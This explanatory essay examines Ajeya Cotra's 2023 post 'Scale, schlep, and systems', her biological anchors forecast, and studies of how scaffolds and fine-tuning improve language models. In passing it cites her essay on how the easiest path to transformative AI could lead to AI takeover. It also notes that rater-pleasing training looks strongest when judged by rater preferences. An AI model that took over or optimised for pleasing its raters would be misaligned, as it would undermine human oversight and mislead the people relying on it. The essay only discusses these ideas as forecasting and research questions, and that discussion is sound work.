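# "Scale, schlep, and systems": Ajeya Cotra on how transformative AI could arrive

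## What the post says and the terms it uses

"Scale, schlep, and systems" is a short essay about why language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improved so quickly in the early 2020s and why they would probably keep improving. Ajeya Cotra published it on 10 October 2023 on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI she had started that year with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper co-drafted the post, and Isabel Juniewicz helped with the research. Cotra argues that developers got most of the gains by training larger models with more computation, and the rest through "schlep", the dull practical work of turning a model into something people can use. She expected both to advance rapidly.

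When she wrote the post, Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. She had joined in July 2016 as a research analyst, and in 2020 she wrote the "biological anchors" forecast, which uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation a world-changing AI would need. She is now on the technical staff of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. There she studies the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

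When Cotra and Piper announced the blog, they said much of their thinking was either unwritten or in long technical reports, and they wanted to reach readers beyond the specialist forums where such reports circulate. The October post fits that purpose, since it has no equations or forecasting model and Cotra argues mostly from examples.

It also follows an August 2023 post, *Language models surprised us*, in which the same two writers collected evidence that experts had not foreseen the progress. In mid-2021 a group of forecasters with strong track records predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects. The best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, they predicted about 13%, and the result was 50%. The October post tries to explain that surprise.

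### The terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word of a text. It answers a question by producing one word, adding that word to the text, and predicting the next until the answer is complete. It cannot go back and change a word, and Cotra compares this to taking an exam by answering every question on the spot, as if on live television.

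Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Cotra treats training compute as the most important measure of scale, but she uses "scale" for more than that. It covers larger models, larger datasets and more computation, and also doing all of this more efficiently as time passes. A developer can buy more chips, or buy chips that do more operations per dollar, or adopt a better training method that gets more out of each operation. Multiplied together, these give what forecasters call effective compute:

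effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of the training method

A developer who doubles all three scales up eightfold while only doubling its budget. The formula is not in the post, but it shows how much Cotra's term "scale" covers.

"Schlep" comes from a Yiddish verb meaning to drag or haul. In American English it also means a tedious, unpleasant task. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, popularized the word among start-ups in *Schlep Blindness* (2012). He argued that programmers overlook good business ideas because they shrink from the chores involved. His main example was the payments company Stripe. For over a decade, thousands of programmers knew that taking payments online was painful, but they built recipe sites instead, because fixing payments meant negotiating with banks and handling fraud.

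Cotra borrows the word for work on language models. Her list includes:

- writing prompts that draw better answers out of a model;
- adding steps that check facts, to catch the model's inventions;
- collecting specialised data and fine-tuning on it, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of chosen examples;
- connecting the model to tools such as web search;
- ordinary software engineering.

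Only some of this is schlep in Graham's sense. Cotra's main example of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they liked. That technique came from published research, and it changes the model itself. Her "schlep" therefore ranges from web page layout to new training methods, which is broader than the word suggests.

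Cotra uses "system" to mean a language model together with everything around it that makes it useful. Her main example is ChatGPT. OpenAI had already released InstructGPT, built on the same basic technology, through a test page full of technical settings, and few people outside research used it. ChatGPT hid the settings behind a simple chat window and had 100 million users within two months. Cotra attributes the difference to presentation, user experience and marketing. She defines an agent as a system that makes decisions and acts with some independence. By this definition, a language model is not an agent, but it can be the main component of one.

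She compares models to engines, and systems to cars, motorcycles and jet planes. A car needs an engine, but an engine can't take anyone anywhere until it is built into a vehicle. Her examples of systems include Khan Academy's mathematics tutor and Stripe's interactive documentation. The comparison explains well why one model can power many products, and why a product can improve while its model stays the same. It works less well for fine-tuning, because that part of the schlep changes the model itself.

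The remaining term, transformative AI, does not appear in the post. It comes from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His colleague Muehlhauser later complained, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those from the Black Death and both world wars. AI that made office software much better, or even created several very large companies,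 would fall far short of that.

### The argument

In order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. Scale drove most of the past progress. Each of OpenAI's models from GPT to GPT-4 was bigger than the last, and performance rose with size. On college-level multiple-choice tests, Cotra gives GPT-2 an F-minus and GPT-4 a B-plus.
2. Scale should keep paying. She expects dramatic gains to continue for "at least another couple of orders of magnitude", which means about a hundredfold increase, and she expects GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to show them.
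3. Schlep improves a model of any given size. Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, raises its scores with no further training. Cotra thinks schlep would probably bring major economic change within a decade even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4.
4. Larger models gain more from schlep. Chain-of-thought prompting works only on models above a certain size, and it helps the strongest ones most. A scratchpad, as she puts it, does more for a genius mathematician than for a six-year-old.
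5. Systems combine the two. An agent such as Auto-GPT, which was unreliable in 2023, improves when developers work on the software around the model and improves again when a better model goes inside.
6. Improvement should therefore be rapid along several lines at once, and the improvements could reinforce one another.

Cotra claims that larger models gain more from schlep. This would make scale and schlep what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other, so a slowdown in one would also reduce the gains from the other. A developer with a stronger model has more reason to build elaborate software around it, and good software raises the return on training a stronger model. But Cotra supports this with only one well-documented technique. She invites the reader to imagine the further examples, which are a text editor that lets the model revise its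 work, a separate channel for its private thoughts, and days of note-taking on a single question. Accordingly, she concludes only that the improvements "could" reinforce each other.

Cotra is also confident because many people are working on these problems with a lot of funding. She thinks that even if specific approaches fail, the field as a whole probably won't. That is reasonable, and it would still hold if the field got stuck for a while and then needed a new idea to make progress.

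### From the post to the stronger thesis

In the post, Cotra forecasts rapid improvement in models and systems, together with major economic change. Readers often take it to argue for a stronger thesis, that transformative AI needs no new conceptual breakthrough because more scale and more schlep, applied to existing methods, will be enough. Cotra may well have been sympathetic to this stronger thesis in 2023, but it isn't in the post. She gives no date for transformative AI there, though she offered dated estimates the following month in *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. She also doesn't say how far existing methods can go. She expects scaling to keep producing gains for at least a couple of orders of magnitude, but leaves open what a model at the end of that stretch could do.

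Getting from the post to the stronger thesis takes at least two more premises, and Cotra has discussed both elsewhere.

One is that existing methods are enough to produce transformative AI. In July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra described a route she could imagine working with "very little innovation in techniques". A company trains one large model on a wide range of hard tasks, using human ratings and automatic scores as the reward. The premise is that if the company keeps enlarging the model and making the tasks harder, without changing the basic strategy, it ends up with a model that can advance science and technology by itself. That is very close to the stronger thesis, but Cotra labels it an assumption. She finds it plausible enough to examine but says she won't defend it there, and she lists ways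 it could fail: the necessary model might be too large for anyone to afford, developers might be unable to produce tasks that are hard and varied enough, or training might run into difficulties.

The other premise is that very capable AI would transform the world. Electricity and computers changed daily life enormously, but economic growth in the richest countries stayed at around 2% a year throughout. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that people who expect AI to break that pattern are relying on AI and robots taking over the whole cycle of making more AI and robots, including research, chip factories, repairs and raw materials. A model that does brilliant work at a computer covers only part of that cycle, and the 2023 post doesn't address the physical part.

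A further premise often accompanies these two, though the stronger thesis could be true without it. In *AIs accelerating AI research*, an April 2023 post, Cotra suggested that researchers would hand more and more of their work to AI models, so that each generation helped to build the next one faster. If this went on for long enough without hitting "fundamental blockers", AI would eventually do all the work of designing better AI. This premise makes transformative AI seem nearer, but it also makes the stronger thesis less clear, because AI systems that do research might make conceptual breakthroughs themselves. Someone who relies on this loop can claim only that *people* need not make the breakthrough, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

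Other writers have gone further than the 2023 post. The essay *On the future of language models* argues that fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that feeds a model a structured series of prompts) could each scale to strong superintelligence, but allows that some other form of AI might overtake language models first.

All of this depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Cotra includes improvements in model architecture and training algorithms in scale, calling them "tweaks" that get more out of each operation. Many of them are only tweaks, but the Transformer, the architecture behind all the GPT models, was also an improvement in architecture, and people who study the history usually treat it separately. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, for example, does so and estimates that the other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together amount to perhaps a factor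 of ten. The Transformer's advantage over the older design also grows as models get larger, so no single efficiency figure captures it. If an advance of that size counts as a tweak, the stronger thesis becomes very hard to refute.

Reasoning models, which arrived after the post, raise the same difficulty. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In Cotra's scheme this looks like schlep, and it closely resembles the model she imagined writing notes to itself for days. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* calls reasoning models a breakthrough, alongside the Transformer, and describes a future in which reliable agents require more advances of that size. Reasoning models therefore support the stronger thesis if they count as schlep, but are evidence against it if they count as a breakthrough.

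Cotra's 2022 essay separates existing techniques from new ones more clearly than her 2023 post does. It counts techniques as existing if developers had already used them to train leading models of some kind. These are predicting the next word, imitating people, and reinforcement learning from human or automatic rewards. Feedback on a model's internal computation, for example, doesn't count. By this standard, reasoning models extend known methods, since developers had used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs for years. But Cotra allows the model's architecture to differ from existing practice. Even if a successor to the Transformer turned out to be essential, a determined defender of the stronger thesis could therefore still say that nothing fundamental had changed.

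## Scale, and how the biological anchors model treats it

Three years before the post, Cotra had already built a forecast from scale alone. It rests on effective compute. A fuller version of the earlier formula also counts the length of the training run:

effective compute = spending on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the training run × efficiency of the method

A four-month run does twice as much computation as a two-month run on the same chips. Spending, speed and the length of the run together determine how many operations the chips perform, a total that forecasters call real compute.

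### How the model arrives at a date

Cotra released the model on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked people not to circulate its key graphs widely, partly because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, the model treats compute as the key bottleneck to progress. This replaces a vague question about the future with two that people can at least estimate: how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it.

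The calculation has six steps.

1. Estimate how much computation per second a transformative model would need while running, with the human brain as a guide.
2. Estimate how much training it would need. This depends on the "horizon length", roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word that is about a second, but for running a research project it could be months. Training compute is roughly computation per second × horizon length × number of examples, so going from one second to a thousand makes training a thousand times more expensive.
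3. Make several such estimates from different biological comparisons, the "anchors", and give each a weight.
4. Lower the requirements each year as algorithms improve.
5. Project how much computation the largest developer could buy each year.
6. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the developer could meet. The total is the chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by then.

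| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network, learning from tasks of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
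| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network, learning from tasks of months to years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that this produced a median of about 2050 for transformative AI.

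A simplified version shows where such a date comes from. Suppose the gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI is twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹², and effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, which is about what Cotra assumed. Then

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22

and the gap closes around 2042. The real model gives a later median partly because it lets growth slow down. Spending can't outgrow the world economy for long, and Cotra also put a ceiling on algorithmic progress. For the short-horizon network she allowed a total improvement of about a hundredfold by 2100, and for the evolution anchor about a hundred-thousandfold.

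### The 2022 update

In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gives as the main reason a change in what she thought AI would need to do. She had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon produce an AI scientist. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

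The lower bar also allowed shorter horizons. In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would take examples lasting hours. A model that writes machine learning code may not need that ability, because there is a huge amount of code to learn from and a program shows most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking behind the experiment. She therefore put significant weight on a language model simply scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second, compared with the earlier average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor.

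Her other reasons mattered less. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to about two years of growth at 3.6 times a year. She thought profitable AI products would probably draw more money into research than past trends implied. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had also gone two years without stalling.

One finding, however, implied a later date. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that it should grow in proportion to N. Readers found it odd that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should delay her forecast. It does so because she fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain and then asks how much data a model of that size needs. Someone who started from a level of performance and asked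 how to reach it with the least compute would conclude that the finding brings the date forward.

These reasons did not include a new measurement of algorithmic progress. One reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since more recent data suggested that it doubled every year. The assumption of two and a half years turned out to be her largest error.

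### How fast the inputs grew

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander compares the model's inputs, and those of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year, against an assumed 3.6. Real compute alone grew 3.6 times a year through higher spending, cheaper computation and longer training runs, which matched the growth the forecasters had expected from all sources, including better algorithms. Algorithms also became about three times as efficient each year, a gain of 200% where Cotra had assumed about 30%. By my arithmetic, that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the underestimate of growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither forecaster had modelled.

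The 30% came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. Alexander thinks AlexNet was a misleading benchmark, because its task was easy by then and researchers had already found the simple improvements, while frontier models had much more room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

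With growth of 10.7 times a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 12 years instead of 22, which puts the date around 2032. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for this kind of overconfidence, because it used single fixed values for uncertain inputs such as algorithmic progress.

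Alexander concludes that one wrong parameter can ruin a forecast, and he says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox finds that the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also assumes that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cuts the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes. A faster rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's own model would also require higher ceilings on that progress, because algorithms that triple in efficiency every year would reach a hundredfold ceiling in just over four years.

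The rate is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two to six times a year. With real compute growing 3.6 times a year, closing the twelve orders of magnitude would then take 9 to 14 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises each year at fixed compute, then works out how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. Its central estimate is six times a year, but estimates from separate families of models range from 1 to 50.

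A deeper problem with multiplying compute by efficiency is that the two may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. In very small models, all the improvements tested combine for about an eightfold gain. Extrapolated to 2023 scale, the switch to an early Transformer alone gives a 352-fold gain. In logarithmic terms, that switch accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scale, and most of the rest comes from balancing model size against data, following the Chinchilla paper. A steady tripling every year may therefore be the average of a few large jumps, whose value grew because developers kept building larger models.

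### What the model leaves out

In the 2023 post, Cotra names schlep as a second driver of progress, but the biological anchors model has no separate term for it. The model can only represent something that makes AI more useful as cheaper chips, more spending, better algorithms or a lower compute requirement. In her 2022 update, Cotra expected transformative AI to supplement neural networks with techniques such as search, which the game-playing program AlphaGo used, and retrieval of stored documents. But a tool that doubles a finished AI model's usefulness adds nothing to its training compute, so the biological anchors model doesn't count it.

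The omission could bias the forecast in either direction. Good engineering around a model might make it transformative with less training than the anchors require. But the calculation gives the year when someone could afford the training run, so the forecast is too early if it still takes years to hire the researchers, find suitable tasks and make the training work.

The two works also consider very different increases in scale. In the post, Cotra expects dramatic gains from roughly another hundredfold increase. The model's two middle anchors require about 3 × 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹¹ times the compute of GPT-3, though better algorithms supply part of that. A reader could accept all of the post's claims about scale and still doubt that scaling will continue long enough to reach the anchors.

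### Could a paradigm shift overtake it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the method itself was wrong. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. People could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and it would be strange to describe that change as a steady gain in efficiency. He also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, because either deep learning would produce it before the 2050s or researchers would probably find a better method in the meantime.

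*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that Cotra's argument allows for paradigm changes and doesn't depend on modern deep learning being the method that eventually works. Her report discusses "breakthrough" progress, which would make an impossibly large training run feasible, but knowing that a breakthrough is possible doesn't tell us when it will come. If the anchors are right, a better method can only make transformative AI arrive sooner, so the forecast works better as a latest date than as a best guess.

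Alexander writes that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had happened by 2026. He sees one relevant change in the trends, around 2024, when reasoning models began to use extra computation on each answer. He thinks this change was too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude and affected a quantity that Cotra wasn't measuring. He gives Yudkowsky credit for the either/or argument, since deep learning did succeed early.

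One critic replied that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Progress sped up even though GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. The critic also attacked the averaging of anchors. A chain of five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, usually ends within a factor of about five of the truth because some of the errors cancel, but nothing cancels a guess that has no connection to the truth. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and the critic took this as grounds to distrust the reasoning behind the other anchors. Alexander had defended the average by pointing out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, leaving roughly the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

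I think Alexander is closer to right about reasoning models. A commenter who defended Cotra estimated that these models added about two years of progress, or two of the twelve orders of magnitude. That is a lot to leave out, but it doesn't overturn the calculation. The criticism of the anchors is harder to answer. Correcting the growth rates produces a plausible date, but nobody has built transformative AI, so nobody knows whether the anchors were in the right place. Alexander himself allows that the average may have been lucky.

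### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and returns to scale

The Planned Obsolescence post makes a more immediate prediction that is easier to check. It predicted that GPT-4.5 would do much better than GPT-4 on most tests of practical reasoning, mathematics and science and would easily do many things GPT-4 struggled with, and that "the same thing will happen all over again with GPT-5." It attributed all of these expected gains to more data, parameters and compute.

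OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. Outside estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and about 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 is therefore the fairer test of scale, and its results were mixed. Smaller models trained to reason beat it on many tasks, and OpenAI did not use it as the base for everything that followed. But it was also expensive to run, so OpenAI's choice to build on smaller models doesn't prove that the larger one was no better. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* say compute was their main constraint up to GPT-4, but from GPT-4.5 on they were much more limited by data.

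GPT-5 was released on 7 August 2025 to a cool reception. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) judged it an incremental update, though an impressive one for programming, with 74.9% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* found it slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. These reviews compared it with models only months old. The post's comparison is with the GPT-4 of 2023, and GPT-5 was far better than that model at mathematics and programming. Cotra was therefore right about the improvement, though mostly wrong about its cause. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably didn't start from a much better pretrained model (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). It takes this as some evidence that OpenAI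 expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining.

All of this is compatible with the scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as compute grows. Alexander reports that these laws had mostly held by early 2026, but smaller errors don't guarantee a more useful model. A developer who kept adding nursery rhymes to the training data could keep improving the model's predictions without making it any better at physics.

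Developers also still have room to scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, developers could train such models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped had doubled in a quarter. Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP and data at about 10³⁰, some four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, and thinks cost will slow growth from around 2030. The hundredfold increase that Cotra counted on is well within those limits. But developers in 2026 divide their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking when the model is used, so a tenfold increase in compute no longer simply means a model ten times larger.

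## Schlep and systems, and how much they add to a given model

Some of that compute now goes into improving existing models, which overlaps heavily with what Cotra called schlep. She describes the techniques but measures almost none of them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results for fourteen examples, including most of the kinds on her list. The techniques vary widely in what they change and how much they cost.

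### What each technique does

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt with the working written out, and the model imitates the format. Nothing inside the model changes. The technique helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation before each word, so it struggles to answer a six-step problem in one go. If it writes out the steps, each result becomes part of the input for the next. This makes answers longer, up to ten times longer in the original experiments. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) extends this idea to the software around a model, arguing that a model may be able to do each step of a procedure but not the whole procedure alone.

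Fine-tuning on human feedback does change the model. GPT-3 might respond to a question with the kind of text that surrounds such questions on a website. To turn it into InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 13,000 responses written by people. People then compared several of the model's own responses, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the main model more likely to give responses that the reward model scored highly. The whole process took about 0.3% of the original training compute. Raters liked a small model trained this way about as much as a model over a hundred times larger without this training, but on many standard language tests the small model did no better than before. Because the training aimed to please raters, it looks most effective when judged by their preferences.

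Toolformer is a good example of a model that uses tools. It has 6.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to write requests, such as a sum, in the middle of an answer. Software passes the sum to a calculator and inserts the result, and the model then continues its answer. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on arithmetic, factual questions and questions about dates. It also had a translation tool, but this didn't noticeably improve its translations.

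The best early evidence for checking steps comes from mathematics. A model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a copy of the model, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, picks one. With this checker, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been fine-tuned to answer. Each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as a single unchecked solution. Cotra had in mind checks on facts that a model invents, which is harder because the mathematics checker learned from 7,500 problems with known answers, and most factual claims don't have known answers to learn from.

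ChatGPT's chat window may have been the most valuable example of schlep in the post, though it adds nothing to a model's test scores. It meant users didn't have to deal with options such as "temperature" (how randomly the model picks words).

Auto-GPT puts a model in a loop. The user gives it a goal, and the software prompts GPT-4 to break the goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out, feeding the results into the next round. Users complained that it kept doing more research and rarely got round to the task. METR (2024) found that an August 2023 release did noticeably worse than a very basic agent using the same model. The basic agent had a short prompt and could only run commands and Python code.

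### Why stronger models gain more

In a loop like Auto-GPT's, the model's errors compound. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks (0.9²⁰), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% (0.99²⁰). The same software is therefore much less useful with the weaker model.

Checking works similarly, because a checker can only choose a correct solution if the model has written one. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 100 tries will include a correct solution about 10% of the time. If it succeeds once in fifty tries, they will include one about 87% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since agents can notice and repair mistakes and a model often repeats the same one. But it shows why scale and schlep can multiply each other's effects. Davidson and colleagues also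 report that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

However, a model that already solves 95% of a set of tasks can gain at most five points from better software. Stronger models should therefore gain more on hard tasks and less on easy ones, and the evidence roughly fits. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on a test of everyday research tasks that involve browsing and reading files. At the easier level, the choice of scaffold mattered most for the weakest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, with 23 points between its best and worst scaffolds. At the harder level, it mattered most for the strongest, Opus 4.7, with a gap of 28 points, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

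That result is not very solid. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures halves it to 14. The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two. GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only about 6 points at the harder level. Cotra's claim holds for some models and tasks, but not all.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Accuracy on a mathematics test and raters' preferences have no common unit. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement as a given technique. Take a model trained with compute C, and apply the technique to it. If an otherwise similar model without the technique would need compute C′ to perform as well, then

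compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

The model behind Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on those tests, so its gain on them is equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
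| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Checker choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT's human feedback | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

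Most of the techniques surveyed improved a model as much as training it with more than 5 times the compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times the compute. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With training compute growing 3.6 times a year, a fivefold gain equals about 1.3 years of growth (log 5 ÷ log 3.6), and a 20-fold gain equals about 2.3 years.

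These gains are on particular tests. A calculator helps with arithmetic, for example, while extra training tends to help with almost everything. And if larger models are hardly any better at a task, even a small improvement from a prompt looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the researchers whose results they used had reason to choose tests that made their methods look good. When Davidson's team re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with data from newer models, it was smaller.

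Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. For chain-of-thought prompting, tools and checking, that would give 9 × 20 × 26, or nearly 4,700. But a calculator and a checker both remove arithmetic slips, and each slip can only be removed once. Google's Minerva model is one of the few cases with separate and combined figures. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text improved results on school mathematics problems about as much as using 5 times the compute, and adding a vote among many answers raised that only to 6 times. On contest problems, the same method of estimation gives 1,700 times for the fine-tuning and 1.2 million times for both. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They suspect that returns diminish as techniques are combined, but had too little data to say how fast.

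### Tests that hold the model fixed

Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure for agents, because a language model with no tools can't run code or browse the web however long its developers train it. So researchers have mostly compared the same model's scores in different scaffolds.

METR's 2024 study did this with 195 fairly easy agent tasks. In a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, completed 30%. METR then added tools, better prompts and a reward model that picked among eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI's fine-tuning improved the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low. Even so, the schlep that helped most in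 this study was done by the company with full access to the model, and outsiders couldn't easily copy it.

Commercial scaffolds have improved greatly since then, and many users credit them with much of the recent progress. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in real-world ability came from Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's own scaffold is almost certainly worse. But METR (2026) had compared them by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its result.

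This doesn't show how useful the products are to their users. Companies built them for people who check in and correct the work, but nobody does that in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

The effects are larger in other tests. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that, on long tasks, the scaffold (or "harness") often matters more than which leading model it runs. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the scaffold controls what the model sees and remembers and whether it can try again. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while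 moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues say they would be refuted by an experiment that varies both models and scaffolds on long tasks, uses models of similar ability, and finds that the models account for more of the variation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close, running three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%, while most of the rest depended on the task or on chance. However, the models were not equally strong, and two of them solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. The weakest model, Inkling, solved between 84% and 92%, depending on the scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a broader study, Exgentic, with five models,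 five agent designs and six benchmarks. Among the closed models in that study, the choice of model also mattered more than the choice of agent design.

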